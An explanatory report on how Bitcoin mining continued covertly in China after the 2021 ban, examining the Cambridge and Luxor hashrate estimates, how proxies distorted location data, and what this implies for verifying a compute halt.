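# Covert Bitcoin mining in China after the 2021 ban

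## What is Bitcoin mining, and what did China ban in 2021?

Bitcoin mining is the computing work that maintains the Bitcoin network's records and issues new coins. Anyone with suitable machines, an internet connection and electricity can do it, and until 2021 more of it took place in China than in any other country. In May of that year the Chinese government announced a crackdown. Within weeks outside researchers could no longer observe any mining in China, but by September a large share of the world's mining appeared to be there again, and some has continued in secret ever since.

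China's mining ban is also relevant to AI policy because it is a real case of a state trying to shut down a large, power-intensive kind of computing. A compute halt is a government order or international agreement to stop AI training above some scale. Anyone who proposes one has to explain how outsiders would know that the computers had stopped.

### How mining works

Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, is a public file that thousands of computers hold in identical copies, with no bank or company in charge of it. It grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes. To add a block, a miner feeds a summary of it and an arbitrary number into a standard formula called a hash function. The output looks random, and nobody knows how to predict it. If it falls below a target set by the network's rules, the block is valid and the miner collects newly issued coins plus the fees on the transactions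 inside. Otherwise the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Finding a number that works takes an enormous number of attempts, but any other computer can check it with a single calculation.

The difficulty of the search rises and falls with the number of machines. After every 2,016 blocks, or roughly every two weeks, the network's software compares how long those blocks took with how long they should have taken, then adjusts the target to bring the average back to ten minutes per block.

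A government that closes some mines raises the income of the rest, because over time the network issues the same number of coins a day however many machines compete for them. If half the machines shut down, blocks come at half speed until the difficulty drops. Each machine still running then earns about twice as many coins as before.

Miners began with ordinary computers and now use ASICs, chips built for one task. A machine's hashrate is the number of guesses it makes per second. Modern machines run at roughly 100 to 250 terahashes per second (TH/s), where a terahash is a trillion guesses. The hashrate of a country or the whole network is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), each equal to a million TH/s. Efficiency is measured in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy a machine uses to make a trillion guesses. Multiplying this figure by the machine's hashrate gives its power use.

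A mining machine that runs at 200 TH/s and uses 17.5 J/TH draws 3,500 watts, a little more than an electric kettle, but it runs day and night. It uses 84 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $4.20 at five US cents per kilowatt-hour. Five thousand such machines provide one EH/s and need 17.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. In 2021 a good machine ran at about 100 TH/s and used 30 J/TH, so one EH/s took about 10,000 machines and 30 megawatts.

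On a network of 1,000 EH/s, the 200 TH/s machine has one chance in five million of winning any given block, so its owner would wait about 95 years, on average, for a first payment. Mining pools shorten the wait by combining the work of many miners and sharing out the rewards. Each miner sends the pool guesses that meet an easier target than the real one, and the pool pays in proportion to them. Because the pool has to exchange data with every miner, it sees the network address from which each one connects.

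Electricity is a miner's main running cost, and its price largely determines where mining happens. According to Estecahandy (2023), in *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, a mining farm only has to be profitable, unlike a data centre that stores or routes other people's data. It can operate beside a remote dam or a gas well as long as it has an internet connection, and it can move when prices or laws change.

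### Why anyone can count the guesses and nobody can place them

The blockchain itself contains what an observer needs to estimate total hashrate. Every block records the difficulty in force, and from the difficulty follows the average number of guesses that a block costs. If miners find N blocks in T seconds at difficulty D, then

hashrate ≈ N × D × 2³² ÷ T.

At a difficulty of 20 trillion, close to its value in late June 2021, finding a block takes about 8.6 × 10²² guesses on average. A normal day's 144 blocks therefore imply about 143 EH/s, while a day with only 58 blocks implies about 58 EH/s. Because miners find blocks by chance, an estimate from a day with so few blocks is typically off by about 13 per cent in either direction. Averages over a week or a month are steadier but slower to show a real change.

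A block does not record the location of the machine that found it. Many blocks carry the name of a pool, but a pool may serve miners on several continents. The pools' connection records are the best guide to miners' locations, but miners can falsify them by using a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN), which relays a connection so that it appears to come from somewhere else. Mathis (2021) explained this in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, when the first figures after the ban came out.

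In the spring of 2021, a coal mine in Hutubi county, in the western region of Xinjiang, flooded and lost power. World hashrate fell by more than a third in the following days, according to the Chinese commentator 雷, in *比特币终究是一种化石能源的产物* (roughly, "Bitcoin is a product of fossil energy after all"). Anybody with a copy of the blockchain could see the drop, but they needed news from Xinjiang to connect it with the region.

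### The ban in its official texts

China's 2021 "ban" is a series of orders that several bodies issued over about five months, and not all of the orders prohibit mining.

The first came on 21 May 2021 from the Financial Stability and Development Committee, a body under the State Council, China's cabinet. The committee, chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He, resolved to "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour", as translated in the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. The article noted that the State Council had never before targeted mining companies. A similar account on the State Council's website said the target had widened from trading to mining. The one-sentence resolution did not define mining or set a deadline or penalty.

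Provinces set the specific measures. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) reported that one region had proposed tough penalties for companies that mined, having just opened a platform where the public could report them. Inner Mongolia, Qinghai and Yunnan all acted before Sichuan did in June. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that Sichuan officials had identified 26 suspected mining projects and would shut those they confirmed, while Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) described the same notice as an order to close 26 mines. Sichuan's power comes largely from dams. Because Beijing's stated reasons for the crackdown included coal use and carbon emissions, miners on hydropower might have hoped for an exemption, but they did not get one.

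Two national notices followed in September. The People's Bank of China (the central bank) and nine other bodies, including the police ministry and the Supreme People's Court, signed the first on 15 September. The *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* declared business in virtual currencies to be illegal financial activity. That covers exchanging coins for money or other coins, providing price information for trades, issuing tokens to raise funds and dealing in derivatives. The notice also barred banks and payment companies from serving such business, and overseas exchanges from serving residents of China over the internet.

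That notice mentions mining only in a clause where the central bank and the internet regulator commit to improving their technology for tracking it. The notice does not prohibit mining or owning bitcoin, but it warns that an investment that offends public order and good morals is legally void and that the investor bears the loss.

The ban on mining is in the second notice, from the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) reports that the NDRC issued it jointly with the central bank and nine other authorities, and that it defined mining as using special machines to calculate and produce virtual currencies. The NDRC published the notice on 24 September. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the notice prohibited new mining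 projects and made that ban a criterion for judging how well governments were saving energy. A local official who let a new mine open thus risked a worse assessment.

In October the NDRC announced that it would add mining to the industries marked for elimination in its industrial policy catalogue, according to Global Times' *China's top economic planner to list cryptocurrency mining as abandoned industry* (2021). A month later NDRC spokeswoman Meng Wei set out the enforcement priorities. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reported that the agency would focus on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned bodies that mined. Private workshops with a few machines were a lower priority.

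These orders are administrative notices and did not make mining a crime, so the penalties available under them look modest. Shanghai officials told every data-centre operator to search its own premises for mining and to sign a pledge not to take part. Their notice, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委 市发展改革委关于签署不参与虚拟货币"挖矿"行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), cites the NDRC's text as its authority. Operators who broke the pledge faced special electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

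Chinese companies could also keep making mining machines. This was a significant exception because Chinese firms, the largest of which is Bitmain, build most of the world's supply.

### The revision of February 2026

The central bank's 2021 notice is no longer in force. The People's Bank of China met with a dozen other bodies on 28 November 2025 (*A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*), and on 6 February 2026 it and seven other authorities replaced the notice with Notice No. 42. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted a full translation in *Multiple ministries issued a notice on further preventing and handling risks* (2026). Two Chinese law firms confirm the main points. Liao, Xia and colleagues, of Han Kun Law Offices, describe the repeal of the earlier notice, and *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns* (Xie, Zhang and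 Li, 2026) adds that the State Council approved the new one and that it took effect immediately.

A separate clause on mining now requires provincial governments to find and shut existing mines and allow no new ones. It also bars manufacturers of mining machines from selling them or providing related services inside China. The central bank's 2021 notice had no rule on machine makers. The new clause does not forbid making the machines and does not mention exports.

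However, the rules on mining as a whole changed less than the repeal suggests. Liao and colleagues list the inspection and closure of mines among the measures that No. 42 merely continues. The clause cites the NDRC notice of 2021 as its basis, and No. 42 leaves that notice in force. CryptoSlate's *China PBOC Virtual Currency and RWA Notice No. 42* recorded the new rules as in force on 6 June 2026 and classed them as agency guidance rather than statute. More than four years after the ban, ministries still had to instruct provinces to look for and close existing mines.

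### The fall and recovery of total hashrate

Provincial pressure was enough to shut down the machines before either September notice was issued. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), network hashrate reached its lowest point, 57.47 EH/s, on 27 June 2021, about five weeks after the committee's one-sentence resolution and days after the order in Sichuan.

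The low figure is for a single day. The centre's numbers for the United States in June 2021, 26.18 EH/s and 21.81 per cent of the world total, imply a network average of about 120 EH/s for the month, double the value on the 27th. Part of the difference is due to the many Chinese machines still running in early June, and some of the rest may be due to miners finding unusually few blocks that day by chance. Fortune's *That Bitcoin 'hash crash' that happened when China cracked down on mining* (2021) placed the low in early July, as a smoothed average might. The fall was very large on any of these readings.

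The drop in hashrate was also short. By early September, hashrate had risen by as much as 55 per cent from the July low, Fortune reported, and on 21 December it stood at 193.64 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. In February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s.

Much of the recovery came from miners who moved abroad. Danni Zheng, a vice-president of BIT Mining, told Fortune that Chinese owners had probably begun to restart their machines overseas. She also attributed part of the recovery to powerful new machines that were sold before the crackdown and had been reaching foreign buyers over the summer.

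Many of the displaced mining operations moved to neighboring Kazakhstan, where Estecahandy spent three months in 2023 interviewing people in the industry. The head of sales at one of the country's main mining companies recalled getting dozens of calls a day after the announcement from owners in China looking for somewhere to run their machines. A dealer in Astana described buying a huge number of machines that Chinese owners could no longer use at home.

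The electricity figures fit these accounts. Kazakhstan's grid operator found that national power demand in the first ten months of 2021 was 1,500 megawatts higher than a year earlier. At 50 J/TH, a fair guess for the mix of old and new machines then in use, that much power would support 30 EH/s of mining. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, using the pools' connection records, put the country's peak at 27.31 EH/s that October. The match is rough, since other users also took more power and some of the mines predated the increase, but the two figures come from unrelated sources and are similar in size.

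The world's total Bitcoin mining power does not show where the machines are. A machine trucked to Kazakhstan, a new one in Texas and an old one restarted behind a proxy in Sichuan all add to the total in the same way, so its recovery after the ban cannot by itself show how much mining had left China.

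## What do the Cambridge figures show, and why did they read zero?

Figures for China's share of Bitcoin mining in 2021 and 2022 usually come from the mining map of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, part of the University of Cambridge's business school. On this map, China's share of the world's hashrate was 44 per cent in May 2021, zero in July and August, and 22 per cent in September.

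The zero was probably close to correct at the start of July but badly wrong by August. The Cambridge map locates miners by where their internet connections appear to come from, and by late summer many miners in China seem to have been connecting through relays abroad.

### How the map turns connections into countries

A miner connects to its pool from an IP address, a network address that usually reveals the miner's country. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, each participating pool adds up the average hashrate arriving from each country. The pool sends Cambridge these totals and the dates they cover, and can include a breakdown by province, but it does not share the IP addresses.

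Staff at Cambridge compare the totals with public data from services such as Coin Metrics, then merge the pools' figures by hand into one sample. They publish only the merged result, so that nobody can work out what a single pool reported. Finally, they extrapolate from the sample to the world. If 22 per cent of the sample's hashrate comes from Chinese addresses, the map shows China with 22 per cent of the world's hashrate.

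The comparison with public data is a limited check. Outsiders can estimate a pool's total hashrate from the blocks that carry its name, and would notice if the pool claimed far too much, but no public data show how that total divides among countries.

The centre says it assumes in its calculation that a miner's IP address accurately shows where the machines are, that the participating pools are representative of the whole network, and that its regional data for a country are representative of that country.

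The data come from four mining pools. BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC supplied data from September 2019, when the series begins, and the American pool Foundry joined in February 2021. ViaBTC's data end in November 2021, leaving three pools for the last two months. According to the centre, the sample covered between 32 and 38 per cent of world hashrate, depending on the period. The Block's *Latest data shows the US now leads* (2021) put the figure higher, at 44 per cent, when the summer's data came out.

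Most of any country's figure is therefore inferred. In September 2021 the map showed China with 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29 per cent of a network of about 137 EH/s. The pools in the sample handled 38 per cent of the network, or about 52 EH/s, and only about 12 EH/s of that can have come from Chinese addresses. China's share would have been 8 per cent if none of the miners outside the sample had been in China, and 70 per cent if all of them had been. Neither extreme is realistic, but the data do not rule out an error of several percentage points.

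Cambridge concedes that pools formerly headquartered in China dominate its sample, and that early versions of its map appeared to overstate China's share. In its defence, it argues that these pools charged low fees, attracted many foreign miners and ran servers around the world to reach them. By contrast, adding Foundry, a pool with mostly American customers, lowers China's measured share even if no machines move. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* mentioned such "sample restrictions" when it reported the new series in July 2021.

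There is good evidence that the IP addresses were a fair guide to where miners were before the ban. Miners were known to move their machines to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and back to coal-fired Xinjiang when it ended, and the Cambridge map showed this migration. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that in 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese hashrate rose from 14.9 per cent at the start of the wet season to 61.1 per cent at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 per cent to 9.6 per cent. This pattern would be very unlikely if most of the addresses had been false.

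Some locations were false even then. One pool's data gave Zhejiang province an implausible amount of hashrate because miners elsewhere were using relays there. Cambridge corrected this by dividing Zhejiang's hashrate proportionally among the other Chinese provinces in that pool's data. The correction affects only the provincial map, because a miner in Sichuan using a relay in Zhejiang counts towards China's total either way.

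### The series from 2019 to 2022

China's share peaked at 75.53 per cent in September 2019, the first month of the series. It had dropped to 46 per cent by April 2021, before Beijing announced any crackdown. The table shows what followed. Its network totals, and its Chinese hashrate for June 2021 and January 2022, are calculated from Cambridge's published shares and country figures.

| Month | China's share | China's hashrate (EH/s) | Whole network (EH/s) |
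|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 43.98% | 70.9 | 161 |
| June 2021 | 34.25% | 41 | 120 |
| July 2021 | 0% | 0 | – |
| August 2021 | 0% | 0 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | 30.47 | 137 |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | 39.6 | 188 |

The 43.98 per cent figure is for May, though some later accounts date it to April. Euronews (2021), reporting the data on the day of their release, gave 44 per cent for May and zero by July, and *The Great Mining Migration* (2021), on DSHR's Blog, read 70.9 EH/s for May from the same release. The April and May figures may differ slightly in what they cover, because in October 2021 Cambridge removed Hong Kong and Macau from its provincial data for China and renamed the country "Mainland China" on the map.

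January 2022 is the last month for which Cambridge has published country shares. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin Mining Map* is supposed to be updated monthly, with a delay of one to three months, subject to data, but in March 2026 it still ended there. The centre's *Change Log* last records new map data on 17 May 2022, though its entries run to February 2025. The centre kept updating its estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use during those years. Estimates of China's share after January 2022 come from other sources, chiefly the mining company Luxor.

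### How a proxy moves hashrate on paper

Suppose the world network runs at 100 EH/s and one country has 20 EH/s of it. The pools in the sample handle 35 EH/s, including 7 EH/s from that country. The map correctly shows the country's share as 20 per cent.

Now the country bans mining. Every miner there keeps its machines running in place but connects through a proxy in Germany or the United States. The pools record the same 35 EH/s as before, but none of it appears to come from the country that imposed the ban. The map shows zero for that country and adds 20 percentage points to the combined share of the other two. A month later, still without stopping or moving any machines, the miners switch to proxies in one city in their own country. The map shows 20 per cent again, although any provincial breakdown would now place the whole industry in that city's province.

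The effect can also hide a real closure. If half of the country's machines shut down permanently at the time of the ban, 10 EH/s remains on a network of 90 EH/s, a true share of 11 per cent. If the remaining miners used foreign proxies at first and domestic ones later, the map would show 20 per cent, then zero, then 11 per cent. A reader would think the industry had disappeared and then half recovered, when it had halved once and stayed at that level.

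In general, if a fraction *f* of a country's hashrate is behind foreign proxies, then

reported share = true share × (1 − *f*) + *m*,

where *m* is the share of world hashrate that is really elsewhere but connects through that country. For most countries *m* is impossible to separate from real mining. Germany and Ireland are exceptions. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, gave Ireland 4.68 per cent and Germany 4.48 per cent for August 2021 and attributed both to miners rerouting through VPNs or proxy servers, since there was little or no evidence of real growth in either country. Together these shares come to about 11 EH/s, which would draw some 330 megawatts even on good machines. Mines of that size would be hard to miss.

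The two countries' shares show that the map misplaced at least several per cent of world hashrate, but not whose it was. They also don't set an upper limit on the error, because hashrate routed through a proxy in Texas or Kazakhstan would go unnoticed among the large real mines there.

Cambridge maintains that this kind of distortion is normally moderate, because using a distant server costs miners money. When two miners find a block at almost the same time, the network keeps only one, and the other miner gets nothing. A distant server slows a miner's connection, which makes it more likely that a rival's block spreads first. It also delays the news that someone else has found a block, and until that news arrives, the miner's machines are working on a puzzle that has already been solved. Miners with nothing to hide therefore pick a nearby server.

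Miners have only a small incentive to avoid a detour. With ten minutes between blocks, one that adds a fifth of a second wastes roughly 0.03 per cent of a miner's work. That is enough to decide between two servers when nothing else is at stake, but it would not deter anyone who expected to lose their machines if officials found them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance acknowledges this and makes an exception for sudden shocks that change how much risk miners will take. The 2021 ban was such a shock, so the map was least reliable in the months when people most wanted to use it.

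### Could the mines have come back in September?

When Cambridge published the September figure in May 2022, it did not believe that mining had returned within one month either, arguing that it takes longer to find or build sites where mining on this scale would escape notice. Reaching 30.47 EH/s with good machines of the time would require about 305,000 of them and more than 900 megawatts of power. Miners would have had to secretly install about 10,000 machines a day throughout September.

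The map's totals support the same conclusion. Between August and September, the network grew by about 16 EH/s while China's reported hashrate rose by more than 30 EH/s, so the reported total for all other countries must have fallen by about 14 EH/s. Nothing known about that September explains such a fall. Bitcoin mining outside China was expanding, and reported hashrate in Kazakhstan was still rising. It is more likely that the machines behind at least 14 EH/s stayed where they were and only their reported location changed.

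A similar calculation gives an upper limit on mining in China in August. In May, mines outside China had about 90 EH/s. They had no reason to switch off over the summer, because each machine earned more once the Chinese ones had stopped. If they still had at least 90 EH/s in August, when the whole network had 121 EH/s, then at most about 30 EH/s could have been running in China.

The two limits put hidden Chinese mining in August 2021 at between 14 and 30 EH/s, or 12 to 25 per cent of the world total, in a month when the map showed zero. The range is rough because it treats a sample of about a third of the network as exact and assumes the labels for May and September are correct. The top of the range also looks too high, since it allows for no growth abroad. DSHR's Blog quotes a Financial Times count that fourteen large companies moved more than two million machines out of China in the months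 after the ban, and some of these must have been running by August.

The zero is much more plausible for the start of July. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that total hashrate fell by 51 per cent from its mid-May peak of 174 EH/s to its lowest point at the start of July. The remaining 85 EH/s or so was slightly less than mines outside China had in May, which leaves very little room for hidden mining in China.

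Most Chinese machines did stop for a few weeks. Many probably restarted in July and August behind foreign addresses, while owners moved others abroad, and in September the hidden machines began to connect from Chinese addresses. On this reading, the comeback took most of the summer, and the map did not show it until it was largely over.

### Who was responsible for the zero?

Cambridge qualified its claims. In October 2021 Rauchs, who led the centre's work on digital assets, wrote that "declared mining operations" in mainland China had effectively dropped to zero, and in a May 2022 post the centre referred to "reported hashrate". The press often left out these qualifiers, as when Mathis wrote that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated the practice" in China.

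But the centre had encouraged that reading. In July 2021 Rauchs wrote that the ban had made all of China's hashrate disappear overnight. In October he compared June's 38 per cent drop in world hashrate with China's previous share, suggested that all Chinese miners had stopped at the same time, and presented the zero in the pools' data as confirmation. The centre's rules also allow it to postpone publication when anomalies affect a significant part of the sample. A fall from 34 per cent to zero was arguably such an anomaly, yet the centre put warning labels only on Germany and Ireland in that release.

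Doubts appeared at once. PC Gamer's *China's illegal bitcoin miners go off-grid* pointed out that the zero depended on IP addresses showing true locations, a doubtful assumption once mining had become illegal. Criticism grew when the September figure came out. CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) argued that miners had lied about their location while the crackdown looked serious and stopped lying once it did not, rather than almost all leaving and returning. It added that the larger, more visible companies had moved at least part of their operations abroad.

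Cambridge's own explanation differs slightly from this. It thinks that a "non-trivial share" of Chinese miners kept operating behind foreign proxies, and later grew confident enough to use proxies inside China instead. If so, the miners were still hiding their locations in September, and the map showed the right country only because their proxies happened to be in China too. Alexander Neumueller, who led the project by then, was more tentative in The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. He said it was unclear how many miners had unplugged in July and August, but that those in China seemed "more comfortable sharing their location again".

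Miners' use of domestic proxies fits the timing of the Cambridge figures better than the idea that they simply became less afraid of the state. A miner who uses a proxy does not reveal the mine's own IP address to the pool. If fear had made Chinese addresses disappear in July 2021, they should have disappeared again in October, after the NDRC issued its notice against mining on 24 September. Instead, China's reported share in January 2022 was almost the same as in September.

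The pools could also have produced the zero themselves by leaving Chinese connections out of their reports or filing them under another country, even if no miner used a proxy. Cambridge could not have detected this because it never sees the addresses. Ju and colleagues note that ViaBTC, one of the four pools in the sample, had its headquarters in China and found more blocks after the ban than before it. A company in that position might well prefer not to report Chinese customers.

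A reading of exactly zero gives some weight to the suspicion that pools misreported their data. If thousands of miners had hidden their locations separately, a few would probably have been careless, and even one in a hundred would have shown up as a few tenths of a per cent. A decision by three or four pools to misreport would explain the zero more easily. So would a pool's refusal to accept mainland addresses, which would force every remaining customer to use a foreign proxy without the pool misreporting anything. No public evidence settles which of these happened.

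Ju and colleagues study whether networks whose miners use flexible hardware recover better from shocks, and they use the Cambridge map to check how hard the ban hit Bitcoin. They think collusion between pools and miners "seems unlikely". They argue that the map must be roughly accurate because China's share on it before the ban, 43.98 per cent, is close to the 51 per cent fall in total hashrate.

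The comparison is good evidence that most Chinese machines stopped, but poor evidence that the pools reported honestly. If the machines were off in early July, the pools had nothing to conceal then, and their zero would have been accurate even if they were willing to lie. August is the real test of their honesty, because world hashrate had recovered to 121 EH/s and the map still showed nothing in China, but the comparison does not cover that month. Even if the pools were not colluding, the August figure could still be wrong, since miners can hide behind proxies without a pool's help.

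The paper also dates every figure one month too early. It assigns 43.98 per cent to April, 34.25 per cent to May, the zeros to June and July, and 22.29 per cent to August. Cambridge dates the zeros to July and August and the 22.29 per cent to September, and CoinDesk likewise gives 34.3 per cent for June. The paper's dates imply that China had no mining in June, although Sichuan did not order its mines to close until the second half of that month.

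In a second error, the paper overstates how much of Bitcoin's hashrate the ban displaced, putting it at roughly 75 per cent. That was China's share in September 2019, but the paper's own appendix gives 43.98 per cent for the eve of the ban.

At least one outside estimate supports the Cambridge figures for the months after September. In December 2021, CNBC cited unnamed sources who put as much as 20 per cent of the world's miners in China, according to The Block. Five months later, Cambridge published new data showing 21 to 22 per cent. An anonymous industry estimate is weak evidence, but this one was reported before the Cambridge data came out.

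### How much of China's mining survived?

The surviving fraction, which is China's hashrate after the ban divided by its hashrate before, is a better measure of how well the ban worked than China's share of world hashrate. That share also depends on how much mining happens in every other country.

Cambridge's figures put China's hashrate at 70.9 EH/s in May 2021 and 30.47 EH/s in September, a surviving fraction of 43 per cent. For January 2022, Cambridge estimated the United States' hashrate at 70.97 EH/s, or 37.84 per cent of the world total, which implies a global network of about 188 EH/s. China's share was 21.11 per cent, or 39.6 EH/s, so the surviving fraction had risen to 56 per cent.

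Over the same four months China's world share fell slightly, from 22.29 to 21.11 per cent. Anyone who followed the share would have concluded that the ban was slowly working, while the hashrate inside the country grew by 30 per cent. The Cambridge centre gave a general warning about this when it released the data: a shrinking share may only mean that a country is growing more slowly than the rest of the world. The two measures are related by

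surviving fraction = (share after ÷ share before) × (network after ÷ network before).

In January 2022, China's share of the Bitcoin network was 0.48 times its old level, but the network was 1.16 times its old size.

The surviving fraction depends on the baseline. May 2021 includes the first days of the crackdown, so it may understate China's earlier hashrate. Applying China's April share of 46 per cent to the mid-May network peak of 174 EH/s gives a baseline of 80 EH/s, which is probably on the high side. The surviving fraction would then be 38 per cent in September and 49 per cent in January.

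Counting miners in China who used foreign proxies could raise the figure. In January 2022 the map still showed Germany with 3.06 per cent and Ireland with 1.97 per cent, together more than 9 EH/s. If all of that was really in China, the January figure rises from 56 to 69 per cent. Excluding foreign miners who used Chinese proxies would lower it, though they had little reason to appear to be in the one large mining country that had just banned mining.

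A steady bias in the sample would matter less for comparing China's mining before and after the ban than for estimating its world share, because overstating China by the same proportion in both periods would cancel out. But ViaBTC had left the sample by January, and losing a pool based in China probably lowered the country's measured share.

The surviving fraction also measures hashrate, not the number of machines. A miner who replaced an old machine with one twice as fast would double his contribution, and this may explain some of the growth between September and January. Hashrate is still the right measure of computing power, and depending on which of these baselines is used, China had between a third and two-thirds of its earlier hashrate within eight months of the ban.

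## How much mining is in China now?

About 12 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining was in China in June 2026, according to Luxor, an American company that sells services to miners. Luxor put the country's hashrate at about 115 EH/s. Cambridge's estimate for May 2021, the month the crackdown began, was 70.9 EH/s. If both figures are roughly right, miners in China have more computing power today than they had before the ban.

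Luxor publishes the most detailed current estimate, and much of the other published material on the subject repeats it. The company has said little about its method, so outsiders have to check the estimate against other evidence. The best opportunity to do this came in December 2025, when officials inspected mines in Xinjiang and global hashrate briefly fell.

### Luxor's quarterly estimates

Luxor publishes its figures as a world map, the Global Hashrate Heatmap, on its data site, Hashrate Index. According to Luxor's *Hashrate Index Changelog*, the map went online on 26 February 2025, about three years after the last month the Cambridge map covers.

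The figure of 115 EH/s comes from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). The table compares it with figures from Hashrate Index's 2025 edition and from Philpot's two editions in between, published in January and April 2026. The network totals for 2025 are calculated from the published shares and country figures.

| Edition | China's share | China's hashrate (EH/s) | Whole network (EH/s) |
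|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 13.8% | 125 | about 905 |
| Q4 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | about 1,030 |
| Q1 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | 1,066 |
| Q2 2026 | 12.0% | 120 | 1,004 |
| Q3 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | 940 |

Each edition is named after the quarter in which it appears, but its data are slightly older. The Q3 2026 figures are for June. The Q4 2025 edition came out on 6 October 2025, so its figures are for roughly the end of September.

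China's share rose in each of the last two editions, even though its hashrate fell, because mines elsewhere were switching off machines faster.

Luxor gives China's hashrate only in multiples of 5 EH/s, so the small quarterly changes, such as the falls from 125 to 120 and from 120 to 115, are hard to interpret. The drop of 20 EH/s between the Q4 2025 and Q1 2026 editions is large enough to need an explanation.

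Luxor updated the map again on 5 October 2026. *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power* (In Bitcoin We Trust, 2026) reported that the network was almost unchanged at 941 EH/s, while the United States had fallen from 345 EH/s to about 335. All other countries together must therefore have gained about 11 EH/s, but these totals don't show whether China's hashrate rose.

The network then grew quickly. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) reported that the seven-day average hashrate passed 1,000 EH/s in October, the highest level since 3 March. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* later put the difficulty at just over 148 trillion, which implies about 1,060 EH/s when blocks arrive every ten minutes. If China had kept its June share, it would have had nearly 130 EH/s by then.

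### How Luxor makes the estimate

Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the method in one sentence as a weighted blend of mining pool data, ASIC trading flows and firmware adoption trends, but does not give the weights or sample sizes.

Luxor can observe all three because it runs a mining pool, trades in mining machines and makes firmware, the software that controls a machine. Owners can install Luxor's firmware in place of the manufacturer's. Hashrate Index's *2024 Year in Review* (2025) presents this approach as an improvement on maps that locate miners only by their IP addresses.

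The pool data provide little evidence about mining in China. Hashrate Index has listed Luxor's own pool at 28.4 EH/s, or 2.76 per cent of the network. Even if all its machines were in China, they would account for only about a quarter of the 115 EH/s, and many of the pool's customers are in North America. Chinese miners who use it can hide their location with proxies, as they could with the pools that supplied data to Cambridge.

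Trading flows are more promising for a country where miners hide their connections, because a buyer has to give the seller a delivery address. But a broker sees only some of the market, and it knows when machines are sold but not whether they are running. To estimate hashrate from sales, Luxor has to assume how many machines were already in the country, how many have broken or gone into storage, and how many have since left the country.

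Luxor's firmware could give a more direct count of running machines if it reports back to the company and the owner doesn't disguise the connection. But it covers only miners who chose to install it, and miners who are breaking the law may prefer not to install software from a foreign company that collects data.

Luxor's estimate depends as much on how it weights its sources as on the data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China's share was 6 per cent according to the pool data, 18 per cent according to the trading flows and 12 per cent according to the firmware data. Equal weights would give 12 per cent. Giving half the weight to the pool data and a quarter to each of the others would give 10.5 per cent, while giving half to the trading flows instead would give 13.5 per cent. On a network of 940 EH/s, those last two estimates differ by 28 EH/s.

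Luxor's estimate for Iran fell from about 9 to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 damaged the country's power supply, so the map does reflect a large shutdown, at least when the cause is public knowledge. The estimate for Pakistan rose from 0.3 to 4 EH/s in one quarter, which Philpot said could mean new mines or "previously unmeasured operations now being captured in the data". Part of the increase in China's figure, from 125 to 145 EH/s in the second half of 2025, may also come from Luxor finding mines that were already running.

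Luxor's commentary is less careful than its numbers. In the April edition, Philpot, Luxor's marketing director, listed a quarterly change for China of minus 1.35 per cent, but by the company's own figures China's share had risen and its hashrate had fallen by 4 per cent. Although Luxor has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate or play down mining in China, the map is partly an advertisement for its services, and nobody appears to audit it.

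### Which other estimates are independent?

CryptoQuant, a company that analyses blockchain data, has put China's share at 15 to 20 per cent. Given the size of the network in June, that would be 141 to 188 EH/s, well above Luxor's figure. Blocks do not record where miners are, so CryptoQuant must also have relied on pools or people in the industry, and these may overlap with Luxor's sources. The two estimates still suggest how much informed opinion varies. If CryptoQuant is right, Luxor is missing up to two-fifths of the mining in China.

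Other reports that appear to confirm Luxor's figures actually reuse them. In early 2026, CoinShares, an investment company that publishes a quarterly report on mining, described the same concentration of hashrate in the United States, Russia and China. CoinShares took the geographic breakdown from Luxor's Hashrate Index, according to the news site The CCPress.

Cambridge's map is independent of Luxor's because its data came from other pools, but the two cover different periods, so neither can be used to check the other. The university has since surveyed mining companies directly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* warns that the survey probably overstates the American share because so many American firms took part. Illegal miners have good reason not to respond, so the survey would also tend to understate China's share.

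The trade in mining machines provides separate evidence that mining in China continues on a large scale, but it does not show how large. *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025), from the trade publication TheEnergyMag, reported that throughout 2025 several people in the supply chain had described brokers and distributors sending notable batches of machines to mines in Xinjiang. TheEnergyMag could not verify the shipments and said that no public data break down China's hashrate by region.

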